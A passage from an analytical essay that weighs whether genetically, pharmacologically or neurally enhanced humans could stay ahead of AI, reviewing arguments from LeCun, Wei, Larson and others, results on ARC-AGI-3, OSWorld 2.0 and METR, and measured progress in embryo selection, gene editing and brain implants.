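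Having a stake matters more directly when human presence is part of the job. Jones gives the example of South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission. A computer might have proposed policies to minimise unrest, but he argues that the country needed people to gather, remember, weep and forgive. An AI system could not forgive on a victim's behalf, however capable it became. People keep this role because of who they are, even if an AI system predicts the course of the hearings better than they do.

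Stewart claims that people will always be preeminent in one area because they have a central nervous system. It lets them feel pain, joy and love, and so, he argues, fully appreciate how their actions affect others. He considers that appreciation necessary for a sustainable system of ethics, and therefore for leadership. He also holds that a nervous system has to grow and can't be manufactured or simulated.

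If Stewart is right, people are better qualified to lead than AI is, but better-qualified contenders often lose, and many rulers have held power without feeling much for their subjects. His argument would also apply to whole brain emulations, which are simulations by definition, so people who uploaded themselves to keep up with AI would lose the advantage he wants to protect. He assumes that no simulation could feel anything, and no existing test can settle whether that is true.

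### Being ahead and staying ahead

These arguments often mix up three claims: that people have better world models than AI, that people act more effectively, and that AI cannot catch up. Each can be true without the others. A retired surgeon may understand an operation better than anyone else but have hands too shaky to perform it. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature steadier than its owner would, without understanding the weather. An apprentice who is worse than the surgeon in every way today may be better in ten years.

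To show that AI will never catch up with people at some task, someone has to identify an obstacle that no later machine could get around. It isn't enough to show that people beat AI at the task now.

Erik Larson, a fellow of the Discovery Institute, argues in Mind Matters' *Why Human Intelligence Thrives Where Machines Fail* that people have a "perpetual advantage" because they constantly interact with their surroundings and learn from surprises. Alexander Fleming, for example, noticed that mould had killed the bacteria in a dish and inferred that it made an antibiotic. John Snow traced a cholera outbreak to a water pump when most people blamed bad air. Larson thinks language models can't do this, because they are built to give the statistically expected answer and don't learn as they go. That is a reasonable criticism of a program that only completes text. But the advantage would be perpetual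 only if no machine could ever learn by exploring, and tests of AI in unfamiliar games now suggest that some can.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by IBM, says it took people tens of thousands of years of forming concepts to get from images on the retina to the equations of electromagnetism, and that he hasn't seen anything like this in current deep learning. But this was the achievement of a civilisation, and no individual has done it either. A physics student learns the equations from a textbook, and an AI system can train on the same textbook. Russell's comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether one enhanced person understands the world better than one AI system.

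LeCun's position shows why doubts about language models should be separated from doubts about AI in general. In Paris on 16 September 2026, he said that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports. He proposed a different kind of AI, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, which builds an internal representation of its surroundings rather than predicting the next word. He has raised a reported $1 billion for a company, AMI Labs, to develop this kind of AI, so he has a financial interest in his claim about language models.

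LeCun doesn't expect people to stay ahead, either. Goldfeder and his co-authors, LeCun among them, want AI that can learn to outperform people at anything important people do, and can also do things people can't. They say that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player in history, is not objectively good at chess, because ordinary programs play far better. Quoting LeCun on the weakness of language models to support the case for enhanced humans therefore leaves out part of his view. The world-understanding argument depends on AI having no other way to acquire a good world model, and LeCun is trying to build AI that has such a model.

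### A world built for people

People may also beat AI at many tasks without understanding the world any better, because they designed the environments where both work to suit themselves. The AI researcher Jason Wei argues this in *What's left for humans?* Web pages are designed for people with eyes and a mouse, and AI still struggles to click and drag accurately. Most objects suit fingers and thumbs, which engineers find hard to copy. Wei thinks AI would far exceed people on an internet designed to feed text to language models, and machines already outperform people on large production lines arranged for automation. He expects the remaining gaps to be temporary.

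Wei expects private knowledge to protect people for longer. Sellers of very expensive houses often don't advertise, so a broker has to know the right people. He sees no way for AI to win when people guard critical knowledge closely. However, a broker who dictates her notes to an AI assistant has already shared some of that knowledge. An unenhanced broker with good contacts would also beat an enhanced one without them, so private knowledge protects people whether or not they are enhanced.

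The explanations make different predictions about the effect of redesigning the environment. If people lead because they have better world models, an AI system should keep misjudging the effects of its actions even when it gets text instead of a screen. If they lead because of home advantage, the redesign should close most of the gap without any improvement in the AI. If they lead because of private knowledge, the redesign should make little difference until somebody shares the information.

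Redesigning a workplace can also make the work easier. Robots and people both need less understanding to fetch a box from a marked shelf than from a cluttered garage. A fair test would therefore change how the AI receives and remembers information without changing the problem. Something close to this has happened with a set of computer games.

### Learning unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, describes its third test of general intelligence in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test is a set of games, each with several levels on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, and have to work out both by making moves and seeing what happens. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, and relied on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

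The score measures how few actions a player needs. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI takes, the level score is

S = (h / a)²

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. An AI system that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 would score 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. A total of 62.7 per cent could come from finishing every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the baseline, or from finishing fewer levels more efficiently.

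For the human baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them solved completely. The claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that somebody solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all. The number h comes from the middle player among those who finished the level, such as the third best of five.

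In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best AI score on the semi-private set, 55 games withheld from the public, with 0.50 per cent. The foundation stopped each attempt at a level after about five times the number of actions a human took, and a level completed at that limit would still earn about 4 per cent. The low score therefore means that the systems finished almost no levels. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent under the foundation's standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

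Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same games with the Provider Adapter, a different harness (the software that connects a model to the test). With the standard harness, a model keeps only the visible notes it chooses to carry from one move to the next. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories to fit in its memory. Only the standard score is a fair comparison with the 0.50 per cent of March, because part of the adapter score comes from better memory rather than better understanding. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the press, including The Next Web, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent on the adapter with an older model's 7.8 per cent on the standard harness.

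For a comparison with people, however, the adapter may be the fairer of the two, because a human player remembers why she made her last move. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers discount the higher score because rival developers can't use the adapter. That is a good objection to using the score to rank companies, but a weak one to using it to judge whether some AI system can learn these games as well as people do. With the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The median for each level excluded people who failed it, so the typical tester would have compared even less well.

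The gap between the two scores also supports Wei's explanation, because the games and the model were the same and only the treatment of the model's memory changed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had completed any level beyond the first, Sol completed all six once it could keep its reasoning. But tripling Sol's 7.8 per cent on the standard harness would give only about 23 per cent. Better memory helped a lot, and Astra was also a much better player than its predecessors.

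It is less clear whether AI systems have trouble seeing the games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an experiment in which Opus 4.6 scored zero on one game by itself, but 97.1 per cent with a strategy that researchers had built into its harness. On another game it scored zero either way. The foundation concluded that perception was not what limited leading models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) concludes instead that perception matters more than planning, and reports a score of 16.53 on the hidden games of an official competition. Systems in that competition have to run without a network connection, so they can't use the largest commercial models. Both conclusions could therefore be correct for the systems studied.

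Astra's notes are better evidence of a world model than its score. It wrote down where objects were, how they interacted and what it planned to do, in a compact code it made up for each game. In a separate trial where it could also run programs, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, added rules for combat and patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. That is a small version of what Larson said machines couldn't do. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and warns that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

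People were also much cheaper. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid human testers about $13 for each game they tried and $5 for each one they completed. At electricity prices, the energy used by a tester's brain would have cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. So Church's point about the brain's efficiency still held for this task in September 2026, even though AI had become better at it.

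### Predictions without understanding

A system can predict well without a coherent picture of what it is predicting. Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed this in 2024 by training a model on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The model's next turn was almost always legal, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by its answers, they found streets that don't exist, some with impossible directions. The model also performed worse when they forced it to take detours. In 2025 Vafa and another group of colleagues found that a model could predict the orbits of simulated planets well without having learned the law of gravity that produces them.

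These experiments show why good results in familiar conditions are weak evidence of understanding, since a driver with a false map does fine until a road closes. But they don't show that people have more coherent world models than the best AI, because Vafa's models were small and learned from one narrow kind of data, and people's mental maps of cities are distorted too. Games that a system has never seen are a harder test, because it can't succeed just by repeating familiar solutions. An office job can be harder still, because the rules change during the work.

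### Finishing office work

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested AI on 108 long computer tasks. In one, to claim travel expenses, the system has to read the company's guidelines, find the receipts in an email account, match them to bank records and recover the employee's details from an old claim. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the system should do. If the evidence is inconsistent, it should ask the user before submitting the claim.

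The human baseline here is a time rather than a success rate. A skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for the median task. Two people completed each task while checking that it was possible, but they were looking for faults in the tasks, so their success doesn't show how often an ordinary office worker would get everything right.

The researchers score each task against about 27 checkpoints on average. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* explains the two ways to report the result: full completion is the percentage of tasks in which the system passes every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for the checkpoints it does pass. *RSIAgent* (2026) writes both as formulas. If sᵢ is the score on task i, from 0 to 1, and there are N tasks,

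partial = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

full = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

A system that does 90 per cent of every task gets a partial score of 90 and a full score of zero. Which measure matters depends on the work. A half-finished literature search can save somebody an afternoon, but an expense claim with the wrong amount may be worse than no claim at all.

The best system in the original June 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 per cent of tasks. Steel.dev, which keeps a public list of results, showed higher scores by late November:

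| System | Who ran the test | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's authors | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta, its developer | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, its developer | Not listed | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, its developer | 41.7% | 77.9% |

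The rows don't rank the systems because the tests differed. An August update changed some of the tasks and grading, OpenAI used a subset of tasks that run offline, and Anthropic modified both the tasks and the grading for its Fable 5.1 run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls Astra "The world's best computer use model", which these figures can neither confirm nor rule out. They do show that, in general, AI systems did most of the work on a typical task but failed to finish most tasks.

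They can be fast, however. OpenAI reported that Astra took about 40 minutes a task, under half the human median for the full set. Cost is harder to judge. In the June tests Opus 4.8 cost about $72 a task, the same as a person paid $45 an hour, but it finished only one task in five, so each completed task cost about $350. By November Simular, another co-author of the benchmark, was reporting that 28.25 per cent of tasks were fully completed at $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per completed task. An employer would still need someone to check which tasks were complete.

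*OSWorld 2.0* only partly supports the home-advantage explanation. Visual work, such as finding things on the screen, was the most common activity, at 15.5 per cent, so an interface built for people did take AI some effort to use. But the systems could usually control the screen, and they failed because they forgot constraints, missed new messages, guessed instead of asking or didn't check their work. GPT-5.5 did 78 per cent of its work through code and files rather than by clicking, but still finished only 13 per cent of tasks.

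More AI systems are being given ways to operate a computer without going through the screen. The agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, can type commands directly as well as use the screen. If Wei's explanation is right, this should help a lot with work that is hard only because of the interface, but less when a system has lost track of what the user wanted. In the June tests, even the better models finished only 20 to 24 per cent of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of the models tracked finished any task longer than about two and three-quarter hours. People were still better at keeping an accurate picture of a changing situation for hours.

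### Hands and laboratory benches

LeCun considers language models weakest in the physical world. The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field at Brown* (2026) reports that he called them "completely helpless" there in a 2026 lecture. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that in July he said machines can't yet do what a ten-year-old can, and argued that there are no domestic robots or cars that can drive themselves everywhere because language models can't handle signals from cameras and other sensors.

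The absence of robots that can tidy any home is evidence that people understand the physical world better than AI does, since such robots would have plenty of buyers. But the robots might instead be held back by clumsy hands, high cost or the danger they pose to children. A child has a better hand than most robots as well as more experience of kitchens. To test understanding separately, researchers would have to give a person and an AI system the same mechanical hand in the same unfamiliar kitchen and compare how well they clear the table.

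Driving comes closer to that comparison, because the person and the computer control the same car. Wei writes that he took over from his Tesla a few times when he thought it was choosing the wrong lane, but its choice turned out to be right. He concluded that he couldn't hope to drive better than a system that sees in every direction and never gets tired. A few anecdotes can't establish that the car is safer, and LeCun is right that driving on every road in all weather remains unsolved. Still, engineers got a machine to drive well without having to write down everything a good driver knows.

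A lack of hands-on skill also limits how much AI can help a person. In a randomised trial published in 2026, Hong and colleagues gave some novices in a laboratory access to a language model and found no significant gain on the main outcome. This fits the view that laboratory skill is partly tacit, since a chatbot can describe a technique but can't guide someone's hands. The result doesn't prove that view, because the benefit may have been too small for the trial to detect, and the models dated from mid-2025. The trial also tested people using AI, not AI controlling a robot, so it is better evidence of the limits of human-AI hybrids than of how people compare with machines.

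### Influencing people

Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and professional canvassers, whose work depends on judging what will move other people. This suggests that AI doesn't need a body, emotions or a shared life to influence people.

A system can persuade people without understanding them in Jones's sense, perhaps because it knows more facts or never runs out of patience. But the world-understanding argument is about acting effectively on the world, and other people are a large part of the world. If AI changes minds more reliably than experts do, people's richer experience of being human isn't giving them the practical advantage the argument requires. They may keep that advantage in relationships that last for years, where trust depends on having kept promises and having something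 to lose.

### What enhancement could add

By late 2026, the premise that people have better world models than AI had failed for self-contained games with fixed rules, and the premise that they act more effectively had failed for persuasion. People still seemed to lead at finishing long computer tasks, at handling objects in unfamiliar places, and wherever they had information that AI lacked. To outcompete AI, enhanced people need enhancement to widen their lead in these areas.

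A drug or an implant that improved working memory might help people compete with AI on long computer tasks. AI systems fail at these tasks partly because they lose track of instructions and new information, and a person with a better memory or longer concentration would presumably make fewer such mistakes. But Astra's results in the games show that AI can also gain quickly from better memory, which developers added in software, without the testing and surgery that slow down implants.

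Genes for reasoning would help less with physical skill. A surgeon whose parents chose her embryo for high predicted intelligence might learn anatomy faster, but she would still need years of operations to develop her manual skill. A faster implant wouldn't obviously help either, because it could deliver descriptions of how to tie a suture but not the part that surgeons learn by tying one, which nobody has written down.

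Enhancement doesn't give people access to private knowledge. People share secrets with those they trust, and they might be more careful around someone with a visible implant connected to a computer. Editing a person's emotions could even make others trust them less, since part of the reason to trust people is that they can be hurt or shamed.

An enhanced body is a more promising way to extend people's physical lead. Paralysed patients already control robotic limbs through brain–computer interfaces, and a healthy person might one day use an extra arm stronger and steadier than their own. The user would bring a lifetime of experience handling objects, which AI may lack for some time. But if engineers can build a mechanical hand good enough to improve a surgeon's work, they can also connect it to an AI system, which would then no longer be limited by not having a good hand.

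## Measured rates of improvement in human enhancement and in AI

Any of these enhancements could still arrive too late, or improve too slowly, to protect the advantages people still have over AI. Scientists have measured how fast AI and several kinds of enhancement are improving, but in units that can't be converted into each other. Geneticists estimate gains in IQ points, implant engineers count electrodes and bits per second, and AI evaluators measure how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a system can do. Doubling times don't make these rates comparable, because each describes the growth of one quantity, and doubling the electrodes in a person's brain may not improve their thinking.

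### Choosing among embryos

Clinics that select embryos for intelligence use a polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many DNA variants. Compared with picking an embryo at random, the expected gain in IQ is

gain = i × s

Here i is how far above average the best of n random draws tends to be, in standard deviations, and s is the spread of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos. For ten embryos, i is 1.54. The spread depends on R², the share of the variation in IQ across the population that the score explains. The genetic variance among siblings is about half that among unrelated people, so

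s = 15 × √(R² / 2)

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. If a score explains 10 per cent of the variation, s is about 3.4 points and the gain is about 5 points.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain if the score explains 10% | Gain if the score explains 33% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 points | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 3.9 points | 7.1 points |
| 10 | 5.2 points | 9.4 points |
| 100 | 8.4 points | 15.3 points |

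Each additional embryo helps less. Going from 10 to 100 adds only about 3 points with the weaker score, and many couples don't get even ten usable embryos from a round of treatment. A better score would help more, up to a limit. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the science of 2016 and 2017, used studies suggesting that common DNA variants account for at least 33 per cent of the variation in intelligence scores. It estimated an upper bound of 9 points for the best of ten embryos, in line with the table.

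The actual gain is likely to be smaller than the formula predicts. Some variants predict IQ partly because the parents who carry them also provide a better home or more schooling, which all their children share. A score therefore predicts differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. If only 70 per cent of the predicted difference between siblings were real, the gain from ten embryos would fall from 5.2 IQ points to 3.6. Embryos also often fail to implant. If each transfer had an even chance of working, and the parents transferred embryos in order of score until one implanted, the 5.2 points would fall to about 3.8. With both losses, the gain would be about 2.6 points.

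Published estimates of the IQ gain from embryo selection differ largely because they assume polygenic scores of different quality. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the scores of the time. In October 2024 The Guardian reported that the company Heliospect Genomics was claiming more than six points for the best of ten embryos, which in the formula requires a score that explains at least 13 or 14 per cent of the variation. *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) gave 11.5 points, which corresponds to a score that explains 50 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom still expected embryo selection on its own to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over the following 50 years.

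Some parents already select for intelligence. *The “Smarter” Babies of Silicon Valley*, a post on the psychologist Howard Gardner's website, describes a family who chose an embryo in the 99th percentile of a score for exceptionally high intelligence. If a score explains 10 per cent of the variation in IQ, children at its 99th percentile will have an average IQ of about 111. Most of these children will not be among the most intelligent 1 per cent of people, and roughly one in five will have an IQ below 100.

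The benefit also takes decades to arrive, since a child whose parents selected the embryo in 2026 will start skilled work in the late 2040s. If every couple in a country chose the best of ten embryos, the average IQ would rise by at most 5 points a generation, or about 2 points a decade. Average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century without genetic selection, although psychologists dispute how much of that rise was a real increase in ability.

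### Repeated selection and gene editing

Breeding is slow mainly because parents have to grow up. Laboratory-grown eggs and sperm could remove this wait. Technicians would make a batch of embryos, pick the best, grow eggs or sperm from its cells, and cross them with those from another chosen embryo. They could repeat this several times before anyone carried a pregnancy. If each round added 5 points, five rounds would add 25. The real gain would be smaller, because each round uses up some of the variation that selection needs, and because any error in the score used to choose embryos would push every round in the same wrong direction.

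Researchers have bred mice from laboratory-grown eggs since 2012, but human eggs are much harder to make. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and produced 82 working human eggs. After fertilisation, about 9 per cent developed for six days, and these embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The method is a long way from producing one healthy child, and repeated embryo selection would need it to work reliably in every round.

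Gene editing could in principle add far more. Hsu's estimate of about 100 standard deviations for improving every site looks fantastic, but simple arithmetic gives the same figure. Suppose N sites affect intelligence equally, everyone has two copies of each, and half of all the copies in the population are the favourable version. The average person has N favourable copies out of 2N, with a standard deviation of √(N/2). A person with all 2N would be above average by

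N / √(N/2) = √(2N)

standard deviations. If there are 5,000 sites, this comes to 100. If genes account for half of the variation in IQ, each of these standard deviations is worth 10.6 points, and the total is over 1,000.

In this model, changing one copy adds about 0.2 points, so a 15-point gain would take about 70 edits. eGenesis, a company Church co-founded, has produced pigs with 69 edits so that surgeons can transplant their kidneys into people. It edits pig cells in a dish and then clones them, which few people would accept as a way to have children. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, tried to change a single gene and did not get exactly the change he wanted.

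Gene editing also requires better knowledge of which variants affect a trait than embryo selection does. A score used for selection can include a variant that has no effect itself but that people tend to inherit along with one that does. Editing that variant would not change the trait.

In Nautilus, Hsu forecast that genetic prediction would improve suddenly once researchers had about a million genomes, which he expected within about a decade. Something like this happened for height, where Yengo and colleagues (2022) used data from 5.4 million people to explain about 40 per cent of the variation among people of European ancestry. Intelligence has been harder to predict, partly because few large genetic studies include a good intelligence test for every participant. Okbay and colleagues (2022) used years of schooling as a stand-in and explained 12 to 16 per cent of the variation in schooling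 with data from 3 million people.

The evidence that human intelligence could be raised well beyond its current range is stronger than the evidence that anyone can do it soon. Hsu points to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose colleague Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate, thought his brain suggested a species beyond man. Livestock breeders have also moved traits far outside their original range. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens of a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same feed, and at eight weeks the modern birds were more than four times as heavy. But fast-growing chickens are prone to leg and heart problems, and a brain changed as much might also have faults.

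Hsu accepted that one would naively expect machine intelligence to advance faster, since tinkering with a machine is easier than changing a species one generation at a time. He expected genomics to close the gap, and better minds and better algorithms to improve each other. Researchers can now use better algorithms as soon as they have them, but genetically enhanced children still have to grow up before they can help improve those algorithms.

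### What implants can do

Implants work on adults, so they avoid that delay. Neuralink, which has the best-known programme, had 21 trial participants in January 2026, up from 12 the previous September, according to Reuters. By late November it had more than 30 and permission from the US Food and Drug Administration for a larger trial, according to *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026). Silverman points out that permission for a trial is not approval of the device, which remains experimental.

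The first person to use the BrainGate system, in 2004, had about 100 electrodes in his brain. Neuralink's implant has over 1,000 (Fortune, 2024), so the number in human trials has doubled about every six years. Similarly, the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording reported in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Progress has been quicker in animals. In 2021, Demas and colleagues recorded up to a million neurons in a mouse, using a microscope and neurons engineered to glow when active, but nobody could use that method on a healthy person's brain today.

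Users' speed has depended surprisingly little on the number of electrodes. Engineers measure it by having people move a cursor to targets on a grid:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct − wrong selections) / seconds

where N is the number of possible targets. On a grid of about 1,000 squares, each correct click counts for 10 bits, so 10 bits per second means one correct click every second. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that three volunteers in a 2017 Stanford study reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second. In July 2024, Neuralink's first user reached 9.51 with only 15 per cent of his electrodes active, according to a fan site, ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. That is roughly 150 electrodes, not many more than BrainGate had twenty years earlier. Most of the improvement must therefore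 have come from something else, such as better software, better placement or more practice.

In the same Popular Science article, Musk predicts that implants will exceed the record "by orders of magnitude in the years to come", but so far they haven't. By January 2026 Neuralink's best reported figure was a little over 10 bits per second, which one participant reached in his first week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Neuralink gives 8 to 10 bits per second as the usual range for able-bodied people using a mouse.

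Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that one BrainGate user typed 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute by attempting finger movements, with errors in 1.6 per cent of words. An earlier BrainGate system that decoded imagined handwriting reached 90 characters a minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports speeds of up to 40 words a minute for Neuralink users who imagine moving ten fingers to type ten letters.

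Decoding attempted speech is faster. Casey Harrell, a climate campaigner with the nerve disease ALS, averaged about 56 words a minute over nearly two years and 1.9 million words, as *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026), a news report, describes. Another system averaged 78. English text carries about one bit of information per character, because each letter is so predictable from those before it, so all these speeds can go on one scale:

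| Method | Words a minute | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting, BrainGate | 18 | 1.5 |
| Attempted typing, BrainGate | 22 | 1.8 |
| Imagined finger movements, Neuralink | 40 | 3.3 |
| Attempted speech, Casey Harrell | 56 | 4.7 |
| Attempted speech, fastest of these systems | 78 | 6.5 |
| Expert typist without an implant | 120 | 10 |
| Comfortable spoken narration | 160 | 13 |

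The people using these implants have gained a great deal, but they are regaining a lost ability. Paralysis often leaves the brain's commands intact but stops them from reaching the muscles. An implant picks up the commands and sends them to a computer instead. In a healthy person the commands still reach the muscles, and this natural route performs better than the implants in almost every row of the table. To show enhancement, researchers would have to give a healthy person an implant and find that she did better with it than with her own hands and voice. Current trials enrol people with paralysis or severe speech loss, so they can't make this comparison. The cursor result comes nearest, with one user pointing at squares slightly faster than people usually do with a mouse.

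In June 2026, doctors gave a woman who had lost most of her speech the first long-term implant from Neuralink's rival Paradromics, a device with more than 400 electrodes, as Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant* reports. By September she was answering open-ended questions and talking to her grandchildren by phone, according to Paradromics (2026). The company also claims over 200 bits per second on its own benchmark, about twenty times Neuralink's cursor speed. But it ran that benchmark before the June implant and measured how much information the device can carry, and nobody has shown that a person can think of things to say that fast.

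### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) compiled measurements from most of a century of research and concluded that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. They measure how many different outcomes a person can choose between in a given time, ignoring variations that don't matter to the task. For example, an expert typist produces 10 characters a second at one bit each, and small differences in how hard the typist hits the keys don't count.

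People take in information slowly even when they hardly need to move, so slow fingers don't explain the low rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube, then put on a blindfold and solve it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a champion who memorises one in 5.5 seconds takes in about 12 bits per second. Short-term memory doesn't seem to be the limit either, since champions who memorise a shuffled pack of cards, and must wait five minutes before recalling it, manage about 18 bits per second.

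The rate varies by activity, from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 28–45 for reading and 30–50 for recognising objects in Zheng and Meister's table. All of these are far below the roughly one billion bits per second that they estimate the senses collect. This gap affects LeCun's comparison between what a child sees and the text used to train a language model. At 10 bits per second, his four-year-old would have taken in about 72 million bytes, less than a millionth of what he counts.

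Musk has said that people need implants because fingers are too slow for communicating with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that he would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and say he could use a telephone instead. They use the term "the Musk illusion" for people's feeling that their minds hold far more than they can express. In their account, people feel this way because they could think about any of a thousand things in the next second, but they can only think about them one at a time.

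Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, has an interest in disagreeing, but he concedes much of this in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He observes that if behaviour carries less than 100 bits per second, a 1959 modem could transmit everything a person decides to do. On that view, thinking itself would most need an upgrade. He still wants faster implants, for two reasons. A device has to record the brain in detail even to extract a simple message, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a few characters on a number plate. People also care about more than getting a task done. Someone could play golf by sending a robot short text commands, but it wouldn't be much fun. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but neither is evidence that implants would make people think faster.

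*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains why an implant that collects more data does not necessarily let its user communicate more. Software can decode only part of the data an implant can carry, and only part of what it decodes is something the user wants to send. Angle told the New York Times that the Paradromics device can detect a word whether the patient tries to say it, imagines it or hears it, so the system must work out which words she wants to say aloud. As implants read more of the brain, they will pick up more half-formed and rejected thoughts, and users will have to confirm what they meant. Prediction can speed this up, as it does on a phone, but people can confirm messages only as fast as they can decide what to say.

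Sending information into the brain raises a similar problem. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could one day write facts into memory, but doubts that it could install a physical skill. A pianist's brain activity fits her own hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes. Copying it into somebody with longer fingers would give him commands that don't fit his hands. Stimulation might help him learn faster, but he would still have to practise.

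Transferring information faster wouldn't necessarily help people understand it sooner. A mathematician may spend a year on a proof that takes a minute to state, and stating it faster would save her less than a minute. To shorten the year, an enhancement would have to improve her thinking.

The figure of 10 bits per second does not prove such an improvement impossible. Zheng and Meister say nobody knows why human thought is so slow, when a single neuron can transmit information at about the same rate as the whole person. Part of the answer is that people do demanding tasks one at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider moves in sequence. If researchers found what limits people to one train of thought, they might be able to add a second, which would help far more than another thousand electrodes. Jiang also notes that existing measurements come from people acting through natural bodies,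 so they can't rule out faster planning inside the brain.

Computers have no comparable limit. Zheng and Meister point out that organisers allow programs to play StarCraft against people only after slowing them to a human rate of action. Faster implants wouldn't remove this advantage. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that controlling ten computers by thought would be of little use if an AI system could control a million.

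### Drugs, brain stimulation and emulation

Drugs have small effects on healthy people's mental performance. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, combined trials of three stimulants. Modafinil improved performance on mental tests by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, by 0.21, while amphetamine had no clear effect. If these gains applied to IQ, they would be worth about 2 or 3 points while the drug lasted. The gains are also one-off, since a methylphenidate pill does no more today than it did when the drug came on the market in the 1950s.

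The evidence on electrical stimulation is mixed. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) pooled studies that passed a weak direct current through the scalps of healthy people and found no reliable effect on thinking from a single session. Grover and colleagues (2023) found modest improvements from alternating current, which researchers tune to the brain's rhythms. Neither result shows that stimulation is becoming more effective from year to year.

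Whole brain emulation is at a much earlier stage, although the brain mapping it depends on is advancing. In 1986 biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram for a worm with 302 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire project published one for an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000. If growth was steady between the two, the number of neurons in the largest complete map doubled about every four years. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly.

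A wiring diagram is not enough to emulate a brain, because it shows which neurons connect but leaves out much of how strongly they affect each other and how they change with experience. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues built a simplified computer model of the fruit fly's brain from its wiring and correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. But the model doesn't learn, and it doesn't reproduce any particular fly. Researchers have had the wiring of the worm C. elegans for almost forty years and still can't reproduce everything the worm does.

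### How fast AI is improving

The most widely used measure of AI progress is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR finds out how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has an AI system attempt them. The system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. A system with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, more of the shorter ones and fewer of the longer ones.

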